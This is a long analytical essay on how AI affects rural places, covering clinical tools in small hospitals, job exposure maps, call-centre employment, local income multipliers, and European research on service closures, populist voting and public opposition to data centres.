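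A large hospital can detect this problem and adjust the tool, but a small one may never find out. Suppose a sepsis warning misses 20% of cases in the city where developers tested it but 30% in a rural hospital. If the rural hospital treats 20 cases a year, it should expect six misses instead of four. The number of misses would vary by about two in either direction by chance (the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 1.8), so the staff could not tell whether the tool was performing worse. With the same increase in the miss rate, a city hospital with 1,000 cases would see 300 misses instead of 200. Its staff would notice, because chance accounts for a difference of only about 13.

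Rural hospitals could get around this by pooling their records. Several states are using their grants to create groups that help rural facilities choose or monitor AI tools, according to KFF Health News. These groups may be more valuable than some of the tools, particularly since Jordan Everson, a Georgetown University researcher, thinks rural organisations run a high risk of signing contracts they will regret.

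AI software is also harder to run in rural areas. Huang, Williams and Helle (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a paper for the National Rural Health Association, list slow broadband, old hardware and too few IT staff among the obstacles. They add that many tools are designed for the routines of a large urban hospital, where different people take in, examine and discharge the patient. In a rural clinic, one nurse may do all of that and have no time for training on the tools. They also warn that where patients have few other options, some will turn to general chatbots that nobody has checked for medical use.

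Advice from an AI tool helps only if somebody can act on it. If a monitor detects a failing heart in a city, an ambulance may arrive within minutes, but the same warning may come too late for a patient an hour from the nearest cardiologist. Developers could set the tool to raise the alarm earlier, but earlier signs are less certain, so it would raise more false alarms, and each could mean a long and expensive trip. The best setting therefore differs between remote places and cities, even if the software predicts equally well in both.

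### Phone agents, taxis and farm forecasts

The US Social Security Administration has automated more of its phone line while its staff numbers have fallen, and it has planned for far fewer office visits. This is closer to replacing a service than most rural health plans are. Callers with simple questions benefit, and rural callers don't need broadband to use the line. If the system settles enough of these questions, queues to see clerks should also get shorter, provided the agency keeps the clerks. Shorter queues would matter a great deal, since Deshpande and Li found that crowded offices deterred more disability applicants than distance did.

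The people with most to lose are probably those who do not know what to ask, such as the applicants with less obvious disabilities who often gave up when offices closed. A clerk can notice that a caller asking about a lost card may also qualify for disability benefits. An automated agent could do this too if designed to, but a chatbot limited to common questions is unlikely to. The agency could check whether people are losing out by comparing the number of successful claims in each county before and after it introduces automation, as Deshpande and Li did for office closures.

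Driverless taxis have started in places with many passengers. Waymo, the largest American operator, opened to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. In principle, removing the driver should help most in thinly populated places, where taxi drivers spend much of the day waiting or driving empty and fares barely cover their wages. But the operator then has to map the streets in detail, run a depot to charge and clean the cars, and pay staff to help when a car gets stuck. It can spread these fixed costs over thousands of rides a day in a big city, but not in a small town.

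In 2022, public agencies and local partners began a trial of self-driving minivans in rural Grand Rapids, Minnesota, mainly for people who have trouble getting around. The vans filled a gap in transport, but they kept a human operator on board, saved no wages and depended on outside funding.

Few rigorous studies cover AI services in rural areas of poorer countries. For health care in rural Asia, *Advancing Rural Healthcare in Asia* found 14 studies published between 2020 and 2024. A more encouraging example comes from farming in India, where in 2025 the agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers have to decide what to plant before the rains come, and few had a local forecast that early.

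There is good evidence that farmers act on such forecasts. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, India. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs. The forecasts did not come from AI, so the trial shows the value of an early forecast but not the quality of the ministry's. A wrong forecast could do a lot of damage, because millions of farmers would make the same mistake in the same season.

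The service avoids most of the problems of using AI in a remote clinic. It works on a basic phone and needs no local staff to maintain it. Forecasters can check its accuracy against past rainfall records before anyone relies on it. Recipients can act on the message without waiting for help, provided they can afford to change what they plant.

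## Where do service jobs disappear, and where do the gains go?

No Indian village lost a job to the monsoon forecasts, because nobody there made a living from forecasting. When AI replaces a clerk or a call-centre agent, the place where that person worked loses a wage as well as a service. Earlier automation took jobs mostly from small towns and industrial regions, but current maps show that large office cities are the most exposed to AI.

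### Why the map looks different this time

Robots and simple software took over routine work, much of it outside the big cities. The OECD's *AI and automation are shifting skills and deepening regional labour shortages* puts the risk from this older automation more than 10 percentage points higher in rural areas than in cities in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, but under two points higher in the United Kingdom. Generative AI is better suited to office work. The OECD (2024) estimated that 32% of urban workers and 21% of rural workers were exposed to it, and expected it to widen existing income gaps.

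*The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, from the Washington research organisation Brookings, gives a score for every US county. The score is the average, across all local jobs, of OpenAI's ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up. If clerks are rated 60% and farm workers 10%, a county with 200 clerks and 800 farm workers scores 20%, and one with 800 clerks and 200 farm workers scores 50%.

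The average score was 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones. Scores varied much more within California, from 42.8% in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, to 26.7% in Mono County.

Each occupation has the same rating everywhere, so a county's score depends only on its mix of jobs. Rural Americans use AI about half as much as metropolitan Americans, so work in a rural county that scores 30% has probably changed less than the score suggests. The score counts both jobs that AI would make easier and jobs it would end. Brookings therefore expects big office cities to see the largest gains and the most displacement, and less exposed regions to miss much of both.

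A newer map, in *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), draws on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. It gives uses where the model does a task almost alone twice the weight of uses where a person works with it. Exposure ranged from 13% to 17% in places such as Massachusetts, California and Washington, D.C., and from 10% to 11% in Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. The ranking is similar to the older one, but both measures give each occupation a single rating for the whole country.

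### From exposure to predicted losses

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, projects that AI will displace 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs within two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The "wired belts" are technology hubs and university towns, which the researchers fear could decline as industrial regions did. The San Jose area, in Silicon Valley, has the highest share of jobs at risk, at 9.9%, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. Small cities with a lot of factory or manual work, such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Enid, Oklahoma, are among the safest.

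Digital Planet took several steps to get from exposure to losses:

1. The researchers used records from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to estimate how much AI already does of each task. They assumed that the most automated tasks were 25% automated and scaled the others to match.
2. They moved every task the same distance along an S-shaped curve. A task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated becomes 94% automated.
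3. They converted the lost tasks into lost jobs with a formula from earlier research on employment, then reduced the losses for physical work.

The second step makes the totals sensitive to tiny differences in today's estimates, which can determine whether an occupation looks safe. On the same curve, a task that is 0.1% automated today would reach only 13%. Distance along the curve also doesn't convert to a fixed number of years, so "two to five years" is a judgement. The index leaves out jobs that AI creates. Its ranking of places is more dependable than its totals because the same assumptions apply everywhere.

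A place can have a low score and still be doing badly. Digital Planet considers 38% of American workers safe from AI, but their jobs are the lowest paid in the country. In the projections, hotels and restaurants lose 0.6% of their jobs, government offices 7.8%, and finance and insurance 16.5%. A small town has fewer office jobs to lose, but they include the jobs at the benefits office and the bank.

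### Fewer ways back into work

The harm from a layoff depends on what the worker can do next. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores 356 occupations on workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, the population density of the places where they work, and how many of them are 55 or older. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations whose workers have above-average capacity to adapt. Software developers and lawyers, for example, tend to have savings and transferable skills.

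Another 6.1 million workers were in occupations with both high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt. About 86% of them were women, and most did clerical work, for instance as secretaries or receptionists. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), another version of the research, puts the figure at 3.3 million, so the total is uncertain, but clerical workers dominate in both.

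These workers hold between 2.4% and 6.9% of jobs, depending on the metropolitan area. Their share is highest in smaller places, including college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky. Such towns often depend on one big employer with many clerks. If Kentucky's government automated its paperwork, many clerks in Frankfort could lose their jobs just as the employer that used to have the most clerical openings stopped hiring. Manning and colleagues warn that their index is less informative when AI affects many related jobs at once, because the evidence behind it comes mostly from isolated layoffs.

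In *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, Jick and Usher (2026) point to Youngstown, a steel town that suffered an abrupt economic change of this kind. The town's experience is a useful warning about concentration, but an office that stops replacing people who leave would lose jobs more slowly than a town whose mills close.

The index probably understates the disadvantage of remote places because it gives each occupation a single score, treating a receptionist in a remote county as no less adaptable than one in Chicago. Manning and Aguirre cite Swedish research in which displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings than those in dense areas, even after allowing for differences between workers and workplaces. Another study they cite found that workers aged 51 to 65 were still less likely to have a job four years after a mass layoff, while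 those under 50 had lost almost nothing because they could move more easily.

A young clerk who loses a job can recover by finding work in another city, but the town still loses a resident. The British places that lost their train service also ended up with fewer young and skilled people.

A smaller loss of jobs can therefore do more lasting damage. Suppose AI displaces 10% of workers in a city and 5% in a town. If 80% of the displaced city workers find comparable jobs nearby but only 40% of the displaced town workers do, 2% of the city's workforce and 3% of the town's are left without comparable work. These figures are invented, and no study has yet measured such rates for workers displaced by AI in rural areas and cities.

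### What has happened to jobs and wages so far

*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that AI is raising wages in cities while rural areas lose jobs. The paper compares 120 regions, a third of them urban, over six years. It uses each region's mix of industries and occupations to calculate its exposure to AI and, separately, to older automation such as robots. It relates changes in exposure to changes in employment and wages, allowing for fixed differences between regions and for events that affected all of them in a given year.

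In rural regions, one standard deviation more exposure to older automation was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the share of people in work, compared with about 2 points in cities. One standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with wages that were 2.6% to 2.8% higher, and the link was somewhat stronger in cities. Even on the paper's own figures, the rural job losses are linked to older automation, while exposure to AI had little relation to employment.

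The paper is also weak evidence about any real place. Tran and colleagues name no country or years and call their panel an "illustrative calibration" of a method others could use. They report passing a test for earlier trends but also list completing that test as future work. Their numbers illustrate what such a study might find, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a measured effect of AI on rural jobs.

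Two papers by the economist Yueling Huang use real American data and find less encouraging effects of AI. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2024) found that between 2010 and 2021 the share of people in work fell more in local labour markets that adopted more AI. Most of the loss was in manufacturing and low-skill services, and among middle-skill workers. This was before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly of a different kind, but the finding shows that AI can hurt the kinds of workers common in weaker regions.

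Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern for wages but explains that it can't establish AI's effect on the whole country, because comparing places shows only which did worse than others. If a bank in one city automates and lowers its charges, customers elsewhere have more to spend, and jobs may grow there. In Huang's model, which allows for such effects, if one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the share of people in work could fall by as much as 0.20 percentage points or rise by as much as 0.15, depending on how much money AI saves.

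Not all city workers gain, either. In Beijing, neighbourhoods with high exposure to AI had a growing supply of skilled workers but stagnant wages after ChatGPT's release, according to *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026). More people were competing for the same kind of work, and AI may also have made their skills less valuable.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good test because technology has already moved their jobs once. When long-distance calls became cheap, companies could answer customers from almost anywhere, so they looked for places with plenty of available workers at modest wages. This favoured regions with weak job markets, such as New Brunswick in eastern Canada, and later poorer countries with many English speakers. Companies still choose sites mainly for the supply, cost and quality of workers, according to the trade magazine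 Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

The number of call-centre jobs is now falling worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

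Yet the Philippines, one of the main destinations for these jobs, added about 60,000 workers in contact centres and business process management in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Philippine growth is compatible with a 5.3% global decline in call-centre employment. If the Philippines had a tenth of the world's call-centre workers in 2023, and their number has since grown by 3.7%, roughly the annual growth implied by the 2025 figures, employment elsewhere would need to have fallen by 6.3% to produce the global decline. The two sources also cover different work, because the Philippine total includes business process management as well as customer calls. Philippine growth is still somewhat at odds with Revelio's finding that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled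 or shrunk, and resolving this would take a count of Philippine phone agents alone.

Call-centre growth in the Philippines may be connected to job losses elsewhere. A company can cut its American call-centre costs by moving the work abroad or automating it, and many still choose to move it. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that call-centre employment overseas is still rising fast. The Straits Times reports that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without AI, and that American proposals to discourage offshoring could slow it regardless of AI.

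In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell almost 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures that Contact Center Pipeline cites. The magazine's contributors believe the real decline is closer to 10% and put staff turnover at 30% to 45% a year. At 30%, an employer could shrink by 5% in about two months by not replacing people who leave. A town could lose its main source of first jobs this way without any announced layoffs, and the people affected would be those the call centre would otherwise have hired.

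Those who do leave seldom move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. In poorer countries, call centres have been a common way into formal office work, especially for women and young people.

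The effect on regions within richer countries that attracted call centres is less clear. Revelio's published figures cover the world and groups of countries, so they don't show whether losses in Britain, Ireland or Canada fell on the regions that had come to rely on these jobs. If a bank closed a call centre in a weak region and kept one near its headquarters, the national total would fall modestly, but most of the harm would be in the weak region.

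### What a lost wage does to a town

Other people's incomes also depend on the wages of a call-centre agent or benefits clerk. The *local multiplier* is the total loss of local income divided by the initial loss of wages.

Suppose an office in a town employs 20 people at 30,000 a year each. They spend half their pay in the town, and 40% of that spending becomes income for other residents, such as shop workers and café owners. The rest goes to wholesalers and other businesses elsewhere. Each unit of wages therefore creates 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units of income for other residents, who spend it in the same proportions. The town's total income from the office is 600,000 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 600,000 ÷ 0.8 = 750,000, which makes the local multiplier 1.25.

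Now the operator replaces all 20 people with an AI service that costs 200,000 a year.

| Invented figures, per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages paid to the office's staff | 600,000 | 0 |
| Income of other residents that depends on those wages | 150,000 | 0 |
| Fee to a software supplier in another region | 0 | 200,000 |
| Operator's saving | 0 | 400,000 |

The operator saves 400,000, while the town loses 750,000 in income. If the operator passes the whole saving on to users through lower charges, and 1% of them live in the town, the town gets back 4,000. If the operator keeps the saving, it goes to the owners. When the payments company Block announced it would lay off about 40% of its staff in an AI-driven restructuring, its share price rose by about 20%, according to Digital Planet.

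Part of the fee for an AI service pays the supplier's engineers and shareholders, who mostly live in a few rich cities. Another part pays for data centres, which may be in a different rural county. Even in the cities, many workers may see little of this money.

The example assumes that nobody finds another job, so the town would lose at most 750,000. If half the staff found work in the town at the same pay, the loss would halve. In a city, most of them might find such work. In a town with few openings, fewer can, so more local spending is lost. Through the local multiplier, that lost spending then removes other jobs that the staff could have taken.

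Savings and benefits also limit the drop in spending at first. Manning and Aguirre cite a study of Danish households, which cut their spending by only 30% of the income they lost after a layoff. At that rate, the 20 workers would spend 90,000 less in the town in the first year, instead of 300,000 less. But American clerical workers often have little saved, and the shops would lose more once that money ran out.

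The effect is quite different when AI provides a service in a town that never had an office for it. The town loses no wages, so the only money leaving is what residents or taxpayers pay for the service. In return, residents may save a day's travel or get a benefit they would have missed, and they can spend some of that money locally. A rural accountant who uses AI to take on more clients also pays a fee to a distant supplier, but keeps the extra income in the town.

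Whole countries can lose money in the same way. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025, largely by doing work for foreign companies, and employs about 1.9 million people. If an American client replaces its agents in Manila with software from an American supplier, its payments no longer reach the Philippines. Philippine firms could keep part of that income by supervising AI systems for their clients, which The Straits Times lists among the more promising lines of business. But that work would probably employ fewer people and require more skill.

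## Does losing local services change how people vote and whom they trust?

When a town loses its benefits office, it loses the service and the clerks' wages, and its residents can respond at the next election. Several studies track votes in Western Europe after governments closed schools and doctors' surgeries or made small towns share services. Far-right parties usually gained, mostly by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The evidence that people also lost trust in government is weaker. None of these studies looked at a service that AI had replaced, so how well they apply to AI depends on what people were reacting to.

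### Italy's small municipalities

In 2010 Silvio Berlusconi's government ordered Italy's smaller municipalities to run ten basic services jointly, including local police, waste collection, public registries and social services. The law covered municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents, or fewer than 3,000 in the mountains, which made up 65% of the total. They had to share at least three services by January 2013 and all ten by the end of 2014. About 200 merged and 1,562 formed joint local governments, while the rest signed contracts with each other.

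Cremaschi, Rettl and colleagues (2024), in *Geographies of discontent*, used this reform to test whether losing access to services helps the far right. Comparing places with good and poor services would not settle the question, because politicians decide where services go, and an ageing town may both need different services and vote differently. The 2010 law applied a population limit set in Rome, whatever the local voters thought. The researchers compared how the far-right vote changed in places below and above the limit, using national elections in 2001, 2006 and 2008 (before the reform) and in 2013 and 2018 (after it). In symbols:

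Y = βX + μ + λ + ε

Y is the far-right share of the vote in one municipality at one election. X is 1 for affected municipalities after the reform and 0 otherwise. μ is the municipality's usual level of far-right support, λ is the national swing at that election, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is how much more the far-right share rose in affected municipalities than in the others.

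The size of that gain depends on which places serve as the comparison.

| Affected municipalities compared with | Far right | Parties favouring redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| All unaffected municipalities | +1.5 points | −2.2 points |
| A weighted mix of unaffected ones that had voted similarly before 2010 | +1.4 points | −2.1 points |
| The unaffected municipality most similar in population, income, age and other traits | +0.4 points | −0.4 points (could be chance) |

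The 1.5-point estimate relies on the assumption that voting in small and larger municipalities would have followed the same trend without the reform. Before the reform, their trends matched only in the mountains, where the affected municipalities then gave the far right about 0.9 points more. Elsewhere, the far right did worse in the affected places in 2013 and gained 2.3 points in 2018. The effect may have been delayed because municipalities did not have to share most services until 2014, but something else could have made small and larger towns diverge in those years. Matching similar places only partly solves this problem, because a village of 800 people has no unaffected counterpart of the same size. The smaller estimates therefore look more reliable than the 1.5-point one.

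This argument also requires that the reform made services worse. Government data for 2010 and 2013 suggest that it did, but only modestly. Provision fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations for local police, 0.15 for registries and 0.07 for waste. These are crude measures based on fines, certificates issued and waste sorted, and some residents may not have minded a drop in fines.

#### Why the far right gained

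Cremaschi and colleagues argue that the far right gained because voters in the affected places became more worried about immigration than voters elsewhere, while far-right parties blamed immigration for poor services. National surveys in 2001 and 2011 asked people whether immigration threatened Italy's culture and jobs. Worry fell in the unaffected municipalities but not in the affected ones. However, the 2011 survey came more than a year before the first deadline for sharing services. People may have reacted to the law itself or to early changes, but few can have felt its full effect.

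In their manifestos, parties that favoured redistribution used more words about public services than the far right did before the reform, and fewer afterwards. One manifesto from the League, the main far-right party in those years, promised "Italians first in access to public services and social housing." Voters all over Italy heard such messages, so the messages alone cannot explain why affected municipalities moved further towards the far right. They would have had to persuade more people where services had worsened, which is plausible, but the study has no direct evidence of it.

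Parties that promised more public spending did not benefit, and in the main comparison their losses were mainly in the poorest third of municipalities. Cremaschi and colleagues suggest that many voters opposed higher taxes and that spending promises were not credible during austerity. Voters did not punish Berlusconi's party for the reform either, and surveys showed no fall in trust in parties or parliament.

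### When the left gains instead

The number of schools in France fell from 65,673 in 1995 to 44,974 in 2022. The national government decides where schools go, so villagers who lose theirs can reasonably blame it. Fernandes and Tavares (2026), in *Ne me quitte pas! School closures and electoral outcomes in France*, compared municipalities that lost their only school with similar ones that did not, before and after the closure.

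In presidential elections, the vote for the Rassemblement National (RN), France's main far-right party, rose by 0.53 points. The vote for the moderate left, mostly the Socialist Party, rose by 0.97 points. The far left and the traditional right lost votes. The RN gained at the first election after the closure, but that gain had disappeared by the fifth. The moderate left had no clear gain at the first two elections but gained more later.

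Which party gained depended on the politics of the place before the school closed. The RN gained where many people had abstained in 1995 and where the mainstream parties had been weak. The left gained where it was already strong and abstention was low. Fernandes and Tavares conclude that voters who still trust established parties turn to the left when they lose a service, while those who had given up on them turn to the RN. Past votes are an indirect measure of trust, but the pattern suggests that a closure adds to existing discontent. Both gains were concentrated in municipalities with an above-average share of immigrants. This only partly fits the Italian account, because the left gained there too.

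Some of the RN's gain may come from people moving away. In villages that had no school and whose neighbours lost theirs, the number of registered voters fell by 3.1%, and the number of people in their twenties by 5.5%. Suppose 100 people vote in a village and 20 of them back the RN. If three of the others move away, the RN's share rises to 20.6% without anyone changing their mind. This is an extreme case, because some of the people who leave would have backed the RN, but the gain is as large as the one Fernandes and Tavares found. They accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

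Fernandes and Tavares found no significant change in the RN vote after a school opened, while the left lost votes. They studied 211 openings in municipalities that had at most one school, excluding places that had also lost one. With so few cases, a modest effect on the RN would be hard to detect.

### Hospitals and doctors' surgeries

Places that lose services are often losing jobs too, so job losses could explain a rise in populist votes. In *A map of discontent*, Fregoni and Leonardi (2025) tried to separate the two effects in Italy. They measured economic distress by the effect of job losses on residents who worked outside their municipality. After accounting for this distress, they still found a link between hospital closures and higher populist votes in the 2008, 2013 and 2018 elections. The result supports the Italian reform study by Cremaschi and colleagues but concerns a somewhat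 different group of voters, because "populist" usually includes the Five Star Movement, which Cremaschi and colleagues count among the parties favouring redistribution.

Fernandes and Tavares cite a Danish study by Niels Nyholt, who found that right-wing populists gained about 0.5 points in local and national elections after a school or hospital closed. In The Loop's *School and hospital closures increase support for right-wing populist parties*, Nyholt points out that closures result partly from people moving away and from efforts to improve quality, so reversing them disadvantages people who live elsewhere.

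In England, nearly 1,700 general practices (local doctors' surgeries) have closed since 2013. *Public Service Decline and Support for the Populist Right* (Dickson, Hobolt and colleagues) compared people in areas where a practice had closed with people where one had not closed yet. After a closure, patients at neighbouring practices reported worse experiences, much as queues grew at the Social Security offices that took in visitors from closed ones. Affected voters became more likely to say they would vote for a populist right party, especially where immigration had risen. Support for Labour, the party voters most associate with the health service, did not rise.

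People seem to react more to changes they experience than to plans. *How voters evaluate public services*, a Durham University thesis, found that people living near English hospitals that officials planned to downgrade did not change their opinions of the health service. If that holds generally, polls taken when an agency announces a closure may understate the later reaction.

### Trust in government

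Votes are an imperfect guide to trust, since people who distrust the government may not vote. In *Place, Perception, and Politics*, Stroppe (2025) used a 2018 survey of about 3,000 Germans to compare their trust in the federal government, on a seven-point scale, with how far they lived from the nearest hospital, railway station and school.

In Germany, people who lived further from a station trusted the government less. Stroppe estimates that someone 10 km from a station would score about 0.2 points lower on trust than an otherwise similar person 1 km away. For comparison, supporters of a governing party scored about 0.65 points higher than other people. Distance to a school made no detectable difference, perhaps because the states run the schools. Distance to a hospital was linked to trust only in some versions of the analysis, and changes in that distance over five or ten years were not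 linked to trust.

Stroppe concludes that access to services influences trust more than local economic deprivation does. Local unemployment and tax revenue showed no link with trust, but the evidence that services matter comes almost entirely from railway stations. The link between station access and trust disappeared when Stroppe compared only people within the same district, although this left few places to compare. The study also covers only one point in time, so it cannot show that losing a station reduced anyone's trust.

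People's sense of fairness mattered more. In a second study, Germans who felt they received less than their fair share trusted the government much less. Trust was lower in areas with more low-income households only among people who felt this way. In a third study, people in thinly populated areas who felt left behind were keener on the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) than city residents who felt the same. Among people who did not feel left behind, population density made no difference. Feeling unfairly treated or left behind seems to strengthen the effects of local poverty and rurality, but Stroppe did not show that it does the same for poor services.

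### Rural resentment

The political scientist Katherine Cramer offers an explanation for why feelings might matter so much. In *The Politics of Resentment* (2016), she describes people in rural Wisconsin who understand politics in terms of where they live. They believe that those in power ignore places like theirs, that cities get more than their share of public money, and that city people look down on their way of life. Political scientists now call this outlook *place resentment*.

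To someone who thinks this way, a closed school is further proof of neglect. Cramer's account could explain why spending promises won so few votes in the Italian towns, since voters who expect the money to go to the cities have little reason to support more spending. It is also compatible with parties deciding whether voters blame immigrants, officials or the capital.

A study of southern Italy described in *Profiting from Neoliberalism* (Cremaschi 2025) fits this account. Between 2014 and 2016, a plant disease killed millions of olive trees in southern Puglia, but containment measures stopped it before it reached similar olive-growing areas further north. The radical right gained votes in the affected areas, especially where people had long had poor access to public services. In interviews and fieldwork, Cremaschi and colleagues found that residents of neglected places shared a belief that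 the state had abandoned them, and saw the dead trees as another example of this. People in a town that has already lost its hospital might see job losses from AI in a similar way.

Place resentment is still an interpretation, and some evidence goes against it. Neither the Italian reform study nor the French school study measured resentment. If the Italian reform had convinced people that politicians did not care about them, trust in parties and parliament should have fallen, and it did not. Stroppe cites German research by Arzheimer and Bernemann, who found minimal evidence that resentment explains the link between local conditions and right-wing views.

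Some neglected places show little sign of resentment. Lüchow-Dannenberg, the least densely populated district of the former West Germany, lost its rail link to the nearest major city in 1997, and many of its villages are more than 20 minutes from the only remaining hospital. Yet the AfD won 7.1% there in the 2021 federal election, compared with 10.3% nationally. Stroppe suggests that the district's strong environmental movement and alternative culture may make people less inclined to feel slighted by their situation.

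### How large the effects are

Service losses explain only a small part of the far right's support. In a French village where 300 people vote, losing the only school adds one or two votes for the National Rally (RN) and about three for the left. In the Italian municipalities, the far right already averaged 17.6%, so even by the highest estimate, service losses raise its support by less than a tenth.

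As a rough comparison, Hüttl's *When Credit Turns Political* found that during Spain's financial crisis, a 10% rise in local unemployment raised radical parties' vote share by about one percentage point relative to centrist parties. That is roughly twice the RN's gain from a school closure, although the country and the parties differ. However, Stroppe cites a review that found mixed evidence on whether local unemployment increases support for the radical right.

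Cremaschi and colleagues consider the Italian effect large for such a mild cut. They calculate that a one-standard-deviation fall in services would raise the far-right vote by two to five percentage points, which they call relatively strong compared with the effect of Chinese import competition. But in the same analysis, the reform reduced services by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. The calculation assumes that a much deeper cut would have a proportionally larger effect, which nobody has observed.

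Published estimates may also be too high, because researchers and journals tend to prefer positive findings. Fernandes and Tavares estimate that the RN gained 0.53 points, with a standard error of 0.23. A gain of 0.4 points with the same standard error would not have been statistically significant at the usual level, and a paper about it might have been harder to publish. If the true effect is about 0.4 points, studies that find a significant effect will tend to overestimate it.

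The evidence that closing local services changes how some people vote is fairly good, because it comes from four countries and several kinds of service, but the evidence that closures reduce trust is thin. Stroppe found no link between trust and either the distance to schools or changes in the distance to hospitals, although Cremaschi's overview cites Stroppe's work alongside Nyholt's for the claim that trust in the state falls when schools or hospitals close.

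### Would a digital substitute soften the reaction?

None of these studies compared closures with and without a digital substitute, and none tested an AI substitute. How a substitute would affect votes and trust probably depends on whether people object to losing the use of a service or its presence in their town. A good AI service could make up for the first loss, but it would not bring back the staff or a building where neighbours met.

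The French results favour the first explanation. Villages without a school reacted to a closure next door much as villages did when they lost their only school, even though they had lost only the use of a school and not a symbol of their own village. Villages that still had a school showed no reaction when a neighbour lost one, and neither did municipalities that lost one of several.

The closest test of a substitute comes from villages where the next school was less than 2 km away. Fernandes and Tavares found no significant effect on the vote there, and they infer that voters did not see this as a closure. But this group was small, and the estimated gain for the left was 0.8 points, nearly as large as the average for all villages. The results are too imprecise to show that a nearby substitute prevents a reaction. A nearby school also still has teachers, so it is a much closer substitute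 for the closed one than a chatbot is for a clerk.

Many bank customers already had a digital alternative when branches closed. Even so, Martín-Cadenas (2025), cited by Fernandes and Tavares, found that closures increased support for regionalist parties. Online banking may have softened the reaction, but it evidently did not prevent it, and it does not suit everyone. In Spain, 64% of bank customers still visit a branch and 58% bank online, according to Banco de España's *In-person access to banking services in Spain. 2024 monitoring report*.

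In England, a practice's closure also affected patients at neighbouring practices, so an AI service could reduce some of the anger by keeping the remaining offices from being overwhelmed. It might do less for people who feel that nobody listens. In Britain, the share of people who believe that most public services are ready to listen to complaints fell from 49% in 2002 to 26% in 2025, according to King's College London's *Big decline in belief public services are listening* (2025). Supporters of the populist party Reform UK were especially likely to feel powerless. The survey does not show that closures caused these attitudes, but faster answers from software may not reassure people who already doubt that officials listen.

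Using AI to fill a gap in services is probably safer politically than using it to replace staff. Cremaschi and colleagues note that most earlier research came from low- and middle-income countries, where poor services did not necessarily lead to political dissatisfaction. They argue that people in Western Europe react to losing services because they are used to good ones and expect them to continue. By that reasoning, a village whose nurse is replaced by an AI service is more likely to react than one that had no medical advice before, because its residents can compare the AI service with what they had.

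A public agency could test this if it introduced an AI service region by region while closing some offices. Researchers could compare votes and trust in places that lost an office before the service arrived, places that lost one afterwards, and places that kept theirs. They would need to follow several elections, because the French left's gains appeared only in the third election.

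## What is the backlash against AI about, and where is it strongest?

The European studies measured how people voted after a school or surgery closed. In November 2026 some Americans could vote directly on data centres, and in almost every local contest they chose to restrict them. People have at least three separate complaints about AI, over data centres, jobs and the loss of staffed services. Opposition to data centres is about as common in cities as in the countryside. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly in big, Democratic-leaning counties. Small and remote places have the most to lose when software replaces service staff, but that complaint is much harder to see in election results.

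### Data centres

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. When Gallup asked the same question about nuclear power plants, 53% were opposed, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

The measured level of opposition to local data centers depends on the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put it at only 49% in February and March, when about three in ten people took neither side, whereas nearly everyone in Gallup's survey chose a side. The trend is more informative than either level. By July, opposition in the Annenberg survey had risen to 61%, while the shares of people who expected AI to be bad for the country or wanted more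 regulation had not changed significantly.

Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural residents in opposition to data centers. Region mattered a little more, with 76% opposed in the Midwest and 63% in the West. But rural residents do worry more about some of the consequences. *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of about 1,000 adults, in which 57.9% of rural residents were very worried about electricity costs, compared with 49.7% in suburbs and 46.9% in cities. Rural residents were also more worried about losing farmland, but not about water. They may worry more without being more opposed if they also see more to gain from new tax revenue.

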